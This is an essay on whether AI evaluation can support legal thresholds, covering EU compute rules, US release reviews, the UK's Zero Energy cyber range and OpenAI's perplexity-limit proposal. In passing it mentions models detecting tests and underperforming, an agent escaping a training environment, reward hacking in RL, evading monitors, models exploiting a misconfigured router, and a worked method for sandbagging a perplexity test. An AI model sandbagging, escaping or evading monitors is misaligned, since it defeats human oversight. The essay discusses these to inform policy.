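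Deciding what to count is a larger difficulty. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the computing for all 100. Developers need not count the computing used to make synthetic data that anyone can download, or to train a larger "parent" model whose abilities they transfer to a smaller one (distillation). The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. These rules are conventions, like the settings in the Rockwell hardness test.

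### Why compute is easy to measure and predicts capability poorly

Compute has several advantages over a test score. Developers can estimate it before training ends, so they can notify a regulator before anyone uses the model. It does not depend on prompts, judge models or the evaluator's skill, and a model cannot lower it by detecting a test and underperforming. The regulator has to rely on the developer's records but can check them against chip purchases and electricity bills.

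A fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable over time because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in predicting text had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model was trained at the EU's threshold, a developer could match it with an eighth of the compute, and the presumption would not cover the new model. Distillation can have the same effect sooner. A small model trained mainly for biology or hacking might also be dangerous in its field while staying far below the threshold.

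Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses after release. In the UK hacking test described below, a typical successful run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 73 million tokens. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the testers acknowledged that an older model, which failed every attempt, might have succeeded with more time or tokens. Both models were probably trained with far more than 10²⁵ operations, so the EU's threshold would have put them in the same category.

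Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers must run tests and report to a regulator, but it would be a poor reason to ban a particular model. The next section covers perplexity, another stand-in that developers can calculate more easily than capability.

### What the EU asks of the tests themselves

Once a model crosses the threshold, its provider has to evaluate it. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how. The code is voluntary, but providers can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act.

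The code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it is true of the test setting and does not come from a fault in the method. Singapore's first GSM8K score was not internally valid, because the software misread some answers. A result is externally valid if it is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. It is reproducible if others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The code also asks for elicitation that matches what a realistic attacker could manage.

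These requirements cover much of what a metrologist would ask for, but they contain no numbers. A provider has to show reproducibility without being told how far two results may differ. It also defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable, and decides which level of risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for factors such as poor elicitation and improvements after the test. The margin works like a guard band, except that each provider chooses both the limit and the margin's width.

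Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk or recall the model, and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In its guidelines, the Commission said it would take into account that outside evaluation was still developing and that evaluators might at first use inconsistent methods. The AI Office will work on a common approach if necessary. Until one exists, a provider facing a recall could cite that inconsistency in its defence.

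### Late standards and later deadlines

The code is a temporary tool until harmonised standards are ready. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements of the Act which that standard covers.

The Act relies on such standards most heavily for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, but the standards are late. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues noted in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) that the Commission had yet to approve the standards that companies needed in practice. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). Its preamble attributes the postponement to the late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and the arrangements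 for assessing systems.

AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists the new starting dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which are 16 and 12 months later than the old ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendment took effect, six days before the first old deadline. The amendment kept the duties for general-purpose models and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement.

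Even when standards arrive, they may not set numeric limits. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into a list of practical checks. All seven checks for human oversight concern procedures and safeguards, such as whether a person can take control of the system. Most of the robustness checks cover whether the system has been tested, for instance under extreme loads, but not how well it must perform. An inspector could therefore complete the list without learning whether the system was accurate enough.

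### Release reviews in the United States

No US federal law sets a compute or capability limit on releasing a model. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

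On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The controls were aimed at foreign users but ended all public access to the models until 1 July. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The government approved a broad launch in July. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps made the framework voluntary in name only, because developers had seen what could happen to a company that resisted. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

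The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, lists basic points still unclear in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, institutes such as the UK's might lose the chance to test American models before release and compare results. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

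Outsiders cannot check any of the five conditions for a regulatory-grade test under this arrangement. A developer does not know what officials measure, how uncertain their result is, or which result would delay a release. The decisions might rest on a sound test, but nobody could cite it to defend or dispute them.

### A "Critical" rating without a number

The UK AI Security Institute published much more about its method in December 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into without human help. Testers had planted a weak route in earlier ranges, but Zero Energy had stronger defences and no planted route.

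Each model had to obtain an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the company's research systems, so success was easy to score. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

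Twelve successes in 12 independent runs give 95% confidence that the model's success rate on this network is at least 78%, but they are much weaker evidence about other networks. The institute measured what NIST's AI 800-3 calls benchmark accuracy, on a test with one question.

The test also had a fault. According to the technical report quoted by Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, a badly configured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. They had no login credentials but effectively started with a foothold. It also helped the models that no security team was watching, one Windows protection was switched off, the software lacked the latest updates, and the institute had disabled the models' own safeguards.

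OpenAI nevertheless rated both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and the institute said its results supported that rating. According to OpenAI, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Neither criterion includes a success rate, a budget or a measure of how hardened the target must be.

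Zero Energy provides evidence relevant to the second definition. The models received only the objective, and the institute saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in earlier ranges. The router fault weakens this evidence, but the evidence still counts because the definition does not specify where the attack must begin. If a law had set a limit on success from outside the network, these runs could not have shown whether the models exceeded it. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

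A sceptic could still dispute whether the target was "hardened". The institute considers Zero Energy significantly harder than its earlier range but, according to Thesis9, cannot quantify the difference. Another evaluator's results for GPT-6 Astra are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test on real software and hardware, the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. The model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels evidently do not measure difficulty for AI very well. Without a common scale, nobody can tell whether the two evaluators disagree or tested different things.

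OpenAI had resolved a similar doubt in favour of caution before releasing GPT-6 Astra, when preliminary tests led it to say that it could not "rule out" the Critical level. The regulator in the licensing example is similarly cautious, exempting a model only when confident that the model is under the limit, but here the company being regulated made the decision about its own product.

### The case for judgement

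The UK result gives some support to the view that regulators can act without a measured threshold. Experts considered what the fault had changed and what the runs still showed. A law with a numeric limit would have needed a rule for faulty tests, and a strict rule would have discarded useful evidence. A fixed limit might also have become outdated quickly. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time it was used.

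One alternative is to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already require safety cases. A developer could combine capability tests with evidence about its safeguards, monitoring and security, and an assessor could reject the case if one part was weak. An uncertain test result would weaken one part of the argument without deciding the outcome.

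A regulator can usually check whether a developer has met process duties, such as running an evaluation, publishing a framework or reporting an incident on time, without an agreed measure of hacking skill. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for starting with safeguards that have consensus and strengthening them as capabilities grow, rather than delaying good rules until perfect ones are ready. OpenAI has an interest in flexible rules, but the EU's postponed deadlines show that waiting for technical standards does delay regulation.

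Courts also enforce duties that set no numerical threshold. British employers must reduce risks to workers so far as is reasonably practicable, and judges have long interpreted this by weighing the risk against the expense and effort of avoiding it. On this view, a judge could decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care with a model in much the same way as for a mine or a factory.

### The case that unmeasured thresholds are arbitrary

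The main worry about case-by-case review is that officials could treat similar models differently. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, described the US reviews as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, for reasons unrelated to risk. It gives no evidence that this has happened, but secrecy would make such favouritism hard to detect.

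A developer would struggle to contest a decision based on unpublished criteria, because it could not show that officials had misapplied them. A driver's lawyer, by contrast, can ask for a breath analyser's calibration records, as happened in Massachusetts. Export control decisions are even harder to contest, because their usual legal basis, the Export Control Reform Act, exempts them from the ordinary rules for judicial review of government agencies. An openly mandatory permit system would be easier to challenge. Just Security, a legal forum, argues that courts would quickly block one that had no basis in statute.

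Safety cases and process duties have a different weakness, which is that a developer can do every required evaluation, write a careful argument and still set its limit too high. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that its members find it hard to set and evaluate thresholds for cyber risks, and that they also weigh their models' benefits to defenders. These companies lose sales when they decide a model is too dangerous to release. An assessor who rejected a safety case would also have to explain how much evidence would have been enough, so that the next developer wouldn't have to guess.

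Much of this criticism is more about secrecy and missing legal authority than about the lack of a number. A secret limit of 70% would be no easier to contest than a secret judgement. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the June order a workable start but objects that it is not mandatory. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. If the criteria and reasons were published, a qualitative threshold such as OpenAI's "Critical" could support an emergency restriction, with court review soon afterwards.

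Measurement matters more the longer a restriction lasts and the closer the case is. It is easier to decide whether to restrict two models that succeed in every completed run on a hardened network than one that succeeds in 4 runs out of 12. The router fault might account for all four of those successes, so the developer could reasonably ask a court to require another test before keeping its product off the market.

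## The proposal to limit AI by perplexity

Developers can count training compute well enough for a law, but compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested limits based on how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reported the company's own measurements and argued that developers should use them to compare models and set shared safety standards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

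Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman propose limiting AI by perplexity, which they call the "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. Under the proposal, a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman want the rules to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. But they do not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or how violations would be penalized.

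As Pachocki describes it, developers would promise not to cross the limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. A regulator would therefore need to measure both perplexity and progress in monitoring, but the proposal has a scale only for perplexity.

### From probabilities to a score

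A language model gives every possible next token a probability. In an example from Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the tester gives the model the words "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", the word that actually follows. The tester does this for all N tokens of a text that the model has not seen, and calculates

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

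perplexity = e^L

where p₁ is the probability given to the first token, and so on. L is called the loss or log-perplexity. A loss of 0.70 gives a perplexity of about 2.01, which means that the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.60 gives about 1.82. Lower is better, so a developer would break a limit by going below it.

Developers measure the loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. This produces a base model. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the developer rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code or solving science problems. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on this second stage. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote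 the article in reply to Pachocki.

### Tokenisers and bits per byte

Each developer has its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Splitting a word into more tokens usually lowers the average loss per token, because the later pieces are easy to guess from the first. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to any limit than they are if the loss per token were not adjusted for this difference.

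The usual correction is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which does not depend on the tokeniser. (One byte stores an ordinary letter.) For a text of B bytes,

bits per byte = N · L / (B · ln 2)

where dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms into bits. Suppose that two models read the same 1,000 bytes:

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
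| Model A | 250 | 0.70 | 2.01 | 0.252 |
| Model B | 300 | 0.60 | 1.82 | 0.260 |

Model B has a lower perplexity than model A, even though model A predicts the text slightly better. If a law set the limit at a loss of 0.65 per token, only model B, the weaker predictor, would break it.

Three OpenAI employees answered Davidmanheim's objection by saying that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment is not hard. Adjusting for different tokenisers is easy with bits per byte, but that measure does not correct for differences in the text itself. According to the Japanese summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

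Testing every model on the same text would still not make the comparison entirely fair. A model trained mostly on code will predict code well, so a legal test made only of code would rate it as more capable than an equally able model trained on a broader mix. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on text collections from different years. Because the training data varied, they compared the models on benchmarks rather than by their loss on one fixed text, although the benchmarks gave noisier results.

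### OpenAI's record

On OpenAI's current test text, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

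Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, the group that publishes time horizons, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The loss would take 2.7 years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, and less than five months at the recent rate. The recent rate is based on less than a year of data, so a forecast from it could easily be wrong.

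The ratio of seven may also be too high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokeniser it introduced with GPT-4o. That model's loss was about 0.904, only 0.006 below GPT-4's. If the new tokeniser split the same code into 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss would be about 0.877 on the old count. The improvement would then be 0.033, and the decline before 2026 would be steeper than it looks. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole curve could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that its test text is small.

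### Perplexity as a legal measurement

Perplexity is easier to define than hacking skill. A law would have to name the text, the unit, the stage of training and how much preceding text the model may see for each prediction, since more context makes the next token easier to guess. The model only assigns probabilities to existing text, so the tester doesn't need a prompt, repeated attempts or a judge model.

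The result can also be very precise. Suppose that the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the test text has a million tokens. If the tokens were independent, the standard uncertainty would be 0.0015, but tokens from the same file resemble each other. With files of 1,000 tokens and a correlation of 0.02 within each file, the grouping formula used earlier for benchmark questions gives an uncertainty of about 0.007, equivalent to 16 days of progress at the recent rate. With only 100,000 tokens, it would be about 0.022, as much as OpenAI's loss fell in a year before 2026. A regulator can keep the uncertainty small by using more text, which is much cheaper to collect than expert-level questions.

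Even if the test text stays fixed, a model's loss on it could fall without any gain in ability. Programmers often copy code, so later training data may contain close copies of the held-out files. The regulator would also be inspecting an intermediate product. A laboratory can freeze a base model and record its hash, but customers use the version that has been through reinforcement learning.

Outsiders cannot currently reproduce OpenAI's figures because they have neither the test code nor the base models. A court would need more than a company's measurement of its own model on its own text. Publishing the figures was still useful, and OpenAI did so even though this gave competitors more information about its position.

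### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan's first objection is that the loss misses what models learn in RL. The evidence comes from comparing losses with scores on AECI, which appears to be Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. oaoage gives these figures:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

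A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large. If AECI works like Epoch AI's index, o3 would score about 79% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 where GPT-4o scored 30%. Anthropic's own models show the same effect on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but index values of 130, 133 and 140.

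Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity does not cover advances outside pretraining, and that letting a model reason in writing does not lower it. Because the proposed limits would be based on "perplexity and other measurements", OpenAI could accept the objection and add a second measure. Pachocki's argument for using perplexity is that surprising new capabilities mainly emerge when models get better at compressing text, which is mathematically equivalent to predicting it. That argument fits the mathematics results of 2026 better than the years before. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models.

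*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes in the loss's favour that it has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A model cannot reach 100% on it, so it can keep measuring improvement. Perplexity also reflects better algorithms and data, which a count of training compute misses.

### Gaming a limit from above

Kaplan also objects that developers could change a model's measured perplexity through the way they organise training or format the test. Under a perplexity limit, a developer would want its model to look worse than it is, whereas on most benchmarks developers cheat by raising the score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model can still be extremely capable, but it gives every Z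 a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite.

Another version would be harder to spot. Suppose one punctuation mark makes up 2% of the tokens in the test, and the developer trains the base model to give it only 8% of its proper probability. The loss on those tokens rises by 2.5 and the average loss by about 0.05, which equals almost four months of progress at the recent rate. The developer could undo the damage in later training.

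Davidmanheim thinks that a base model's perplexity is harder to game than most plausible measures, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known text would be simple. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. They warn that it may be unclear what counts as gaming, because a company might have a good technical reason to change its tokeniser or to train the model to predict several tokens at once, and the model's loss might rise as a side effect.

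### A push toward reinforcement learning

The third objection would apply even if every developer were honest. If developers are barred from improving pretraining, they will put more effort into RL, and Kaplan argues that this could be more dangerous. RL rewards a model for results, so it can train the model to earn the reward in unintended ways. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build more capable systems without breaking the limit.

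Developers could also spend the waiting time finding better pretraining methods and use them all at once when the limit moved. If someone stole those methods, a company outside the agreement could use them immediately. Larsen and colleagues say that nearly every plan for slowing AI has a similar drawback, and they still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance. However, they prefer other ways of slowing AI and want restrictions on unused research as well.

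Kaplan does not reject shared limits. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. These properties are closer to what people fear than perplexity is, but they are harder to measure. A developer could probably dispute a finding that AI had doubled the speed of its research more easily than a finding that its model's loss was 0.69.

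### What a workable version would need

The test would need to use the same secret text for every model and report results in bits per byte. Secrecy would also stop developers from training a model to do badly on the test. The text should include code and several kinds of writing, so that no developer's choice of training data decides the result, and it should be newly written, so that it is not already on the internet. Larsen and colleagues expect that a third party could assemble such a text fairly easily. When the text had to be replaced, running frozen models on both versions could link the old and new scales.

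An independent tester would also need the base model, or at least the probabilities it assigns. Running the model once over a million tokens takes much less computing than testing agents, but the developer would have to keep the base model and prove that the product came from it. As with other secret tests, the developer would risk theft of the weights by handing them over, while sending the text to the developer's servers instead would reveal it.

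The hardest part is linking a model's loss to the danger it poses. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's record can't show whether the link holds, because loss and capability improved over the same years and would look related even if neither caused the other. Loss also has a floor, because some of any text is unpredictable, but nobody knows where that floor is, a difficulty that Pachocki also lists. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30.

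To find a link, researchers could take base models with different losses, give them the same RL, and measure how well each one hacks or helps people with biological laboratory work. They could then vary the amount of RL and see how much the results change. If a modest amount of RL made up for a difference of 0.05 in loss, a fixed limit on loss would give little protection. Until someone does these experiments, a regulator could use a low loss to decide which models need a full capability test, as the EU uses training compute to decide which providers have extra duties. It would need another trigger for models like o3, whose capabilities were not apparent from their loss.

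## When evaluation science could support fixed legal thresholds

Training compute and perplexity can help a regulator choose which models to examine, but a fixed limit on capability needs a test that meets the five conditions set out at the start. Forecasters could estimate when the test will have a published standard, when accredited laboratories will run it, when those laboratories' results will agree, or when a law will set a numeric capability limit. Dated public forecasts seem to exist only for legal restrictions on AI in general, and none covers a limit on a test score.

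### Forecasts of government action

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the clearest dates. It reports a May and June 2026 survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. The survey asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

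Two days after the survey closed, the US government imposed its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. LEAP did not count them, because the models were already public. But officials could meet LEAP's criterion in much the same way, by stopping a release on their own judgement without a test score. The survey is therefore evidence about when governments will act, but only weak evidence about when tests will be good enough to justify the action. The forecasters' reasons were mostly political. Those who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold a Mythos model and the EU's new enforcement powers. Others expected a later one because they thought companies would restrain themselves voluntarily instead.

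In October, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) put the chance of a binding restriction by 2031 at only 20%. This forecast is one of a set about AI that automates AI research, so it probably covers a narrower event than LEAP's forecast does.

Some betting markets come closer to forecasting a legal capability limit, but few people trade in them. In January 2025, Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* gave a 50% chance of a licence requirement by 2028, though a licence based only on training compute would count. A year later, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave a 37% chance of a new federal safety requirement based on a model's general capability in 2026, though a duty to report incidents would count. Traders in *When will a national law be in force in the US* gave a 69% chance of a law whose evaluations or licences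 could block a model before 2029, but only 66% before 2030. The 2030 figure can't be lower, because the later deadline includes the earlier one, but so little money was at stake that nobody had corrected the error.

By October 2025, 49 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had answered sandman's *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (2025). They gave a 60% chance that at least one frontier model would be released in 2029 without an outside test for dangerous capabilities. One careless developer in any country would be enough to make this happen, so the forecast does not rule out a testing law in a particular country.

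Scientists who write about evaluation mostly avoid predicting when it could support fixed legal thresholds. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numeric reliability thresholds, and that computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances about AI. Their discussion of evaluation methods does not predict when this will change. Keller and colleagues' list of open questions in AI measurement has no dates either. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write that better tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months, but this is not a prediction that the tests will be ready by then.

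### What has become of the 2024 diagnosis

Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024), an early account of how the field might mature, also set no date. Apollo, which tests AI models, described three stages and considered AI evaluation to be in the first. In this nascent stage, researchers try out methods. In a maturing field, they agree informally on good practice, but lawmakers cannot yet base comprehensive laws on it. A mature field is "ready for law", with formal standards, statistical confidence estimates and agreed consequences for each result.

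By late 2026 the field has probably reached the maturing stage. The International Network's guidance is the kind of informal agreement Apollo described, and NIST has published methods for calculating part of the uncertainty. Prompts still matter, though perhaps less than they did. Apollo cited a 2023 finding that reformatting prompts could shift some models' accuracy by up to 76 points. In the government institutes' 2024 exercise, much larger differences in prompting accompanied a gap of 9.4 points. The models and tests differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

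One of Apollo's requirements for a mature field is the ability to state that a bad outcome occurs less than once in 10,000 uses. The field is still far from meeting it, because doing so takes roughly 30,000 trials, which is impractical for long agent tasks. The Singapore Consensus still cites Apollo's article as evidence that the science is not fully mature.

The newsletter *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) supported Apollo's aim but warned against recreating methods that already exist. That was good advice, since two of the more useful methods since then, NIST's mixed models and Epoch AI's capability scale, came from established statistics and educational testing.

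Also in 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, compared limits on capability with limits on risk. A capability threshold might be the ability to break into a certain kind of network. A risk threshold would limit expected harm, for example to a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. AI companies had defined their thresholds by capability. Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but base most decisions on capability because risk estimates were unreliable. If the estimates improved, companies could use risk thresholds more directly in their decisions.

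The estimates have not improved enough to support fixed legal thresholds. OpenAI's "Critical" rating still describes what a model can do, and the International AI Safety Report finds no established way to validate developers' decisions about acceptable risk before release.

### Deadlines and what they predict

NIST promised to consider comments on its outline of a testing standard in the first public draft if they arrived by 12 September 2025. The comment periods for NIST's draft AI 800-2 and *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) have also ended, but none of the three documents appears to have reached its next version. NIST (2026) is now collecting comments on a vocabulary for attacks on AI systems.

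*Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a notice from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, describes the UK government's contract for NPL's new centre. The contract includes research on performance measures for highly capable AI, but the notice does not list a test that must be ready when the contract ends.

| Date | What is due | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2026 | End of comments on NIST's vocabulary for attacks | How to measure a model's ability to attack |
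| 22 February 2027 | End of comments on NIST's draft on uplift studies | How much uplift is too much |
| November 2027 | A global framework, if countries do what the UN Secretary-General asked | Which tests the framework would use |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | EU duties for high-risk systems | Numeric limits, unless the late standards contain them |
| March 2030 | End of NPL's contract | Whether a regulator can use the results |

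A deadline records when somebody wants or has promised a result, while a forecast estimates how likely the result is. The EU's postponed dates for high-risk systems show the difference. When António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on 23 November 2026 for a global framework within a year, he was asking governments to act, not estimating whether they would. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites an earlier appeal, with more than 300 prominent signatories, for a binding international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The number of signatories showed support for an agreement, not how likely it was, and governments had not reached one by early December.

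### How long earlier programmes took

Past measurement programmes offer another basis for an estimate. The table shows how many years each took to get from the first systematic comparison, or the first agreed scale, to a major numeric threshold.

| Programme | Starting point | Threshold | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft noise | Scale of perceived noise, 1959 | US limits for new designs, 1969 | 10 |
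| Glycated haemoglobin | Laboratory surveys, about 1989 | Diagnosis at 6.5%, 2009 | 20 |
| Face recognition | First FERET tests, 1994 | US federal limit on false matches, 2017 | 23 |
| Blood cholesterol | US programme to align laboratories, late 1950s | US national guideline, 1988 | About 30 |

Aircraft noise regulation is an encouraging precedent for AI, because annoyance is no easier to define than hacking skill. The psychologist Karl Kryter built a noise scale from listeners' judgements of how noisy different sounds were. Regulators could then measure an aircraft's noise with microphones and calculate its score by a fixed formula. The procedure only had to match people's judgements reasonably well, so regulators did not need a theory of annoyance. AI is harder to test because models can behave differently when they detect a test, and they change faster than aircraft designs.

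Cholesterol is a more discouraging case. The CDC, the US public health agency, began aligning laboratories' measurements decades before doctors had a national guideline. It took until 1984, four years before the guideline, for a large trial to show that lowering cholesterol reduced heart disease. Agreement between laboratories was useful, but doctors still had to wait for evidence about outcomes.

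The median of the four cases is about 21 years. Government institutes first tested the same AI model together in late 2024, so a threshold would arrive in 2034 at the pace of the fastest case and in about 2046 at the median pace. These dates are extrapolated from only four cases, and a different starting year would change both.

The sample also leaves out failures, because people who look for precedents tend to remember the tests that doctors and regulators still use. Lie detectors, for example, are more than a century old, but American courts have not generally accepted any reading as proof of a lie. If the four programmes in the table belonged to a group of ten, and the other six never produced a threshold, the share that succeeded within 20 years would be two in ten instead of two in four. Nobody has a complete list of attempts, so the real share is unknown.

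Lawmakers can also set a number before the evidence supports it, which makes some programmes look faster than they were. In 2012, Washington State voters approved a limit for drivers of 5 nanograms of THC, the main active substance in cannabis, per millilitre of blood. Five years later, the US road safety agency told Congress that THC levels and impairment did not appear to be closely related. But early laws can still be useful, as aviation shows. According to Apollo's history, the US passed its Air Commerce Act in 1926, but safety standards were not backed by statistical analysis until after about 1960. A first law on AI capability could likewise come long before a mature science of evaluation.

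### What could speed the work up

AI can do some of the work, such as writing tasks, building practice networks and searching answer keys for errors. How much time this saves depends on which step is slowest. If AI cut the time needed to build a network like Zero Energy from five months to one, but researchers then needed four years to learn whether scores predicted real break-ins, the total would fall only from 53 months to 49. People would also have to check the AI's work. The Singapore Consensus notes that developers already use AI in safety evaluations, and warns that human operators may struggle to verify this kind of oversight.

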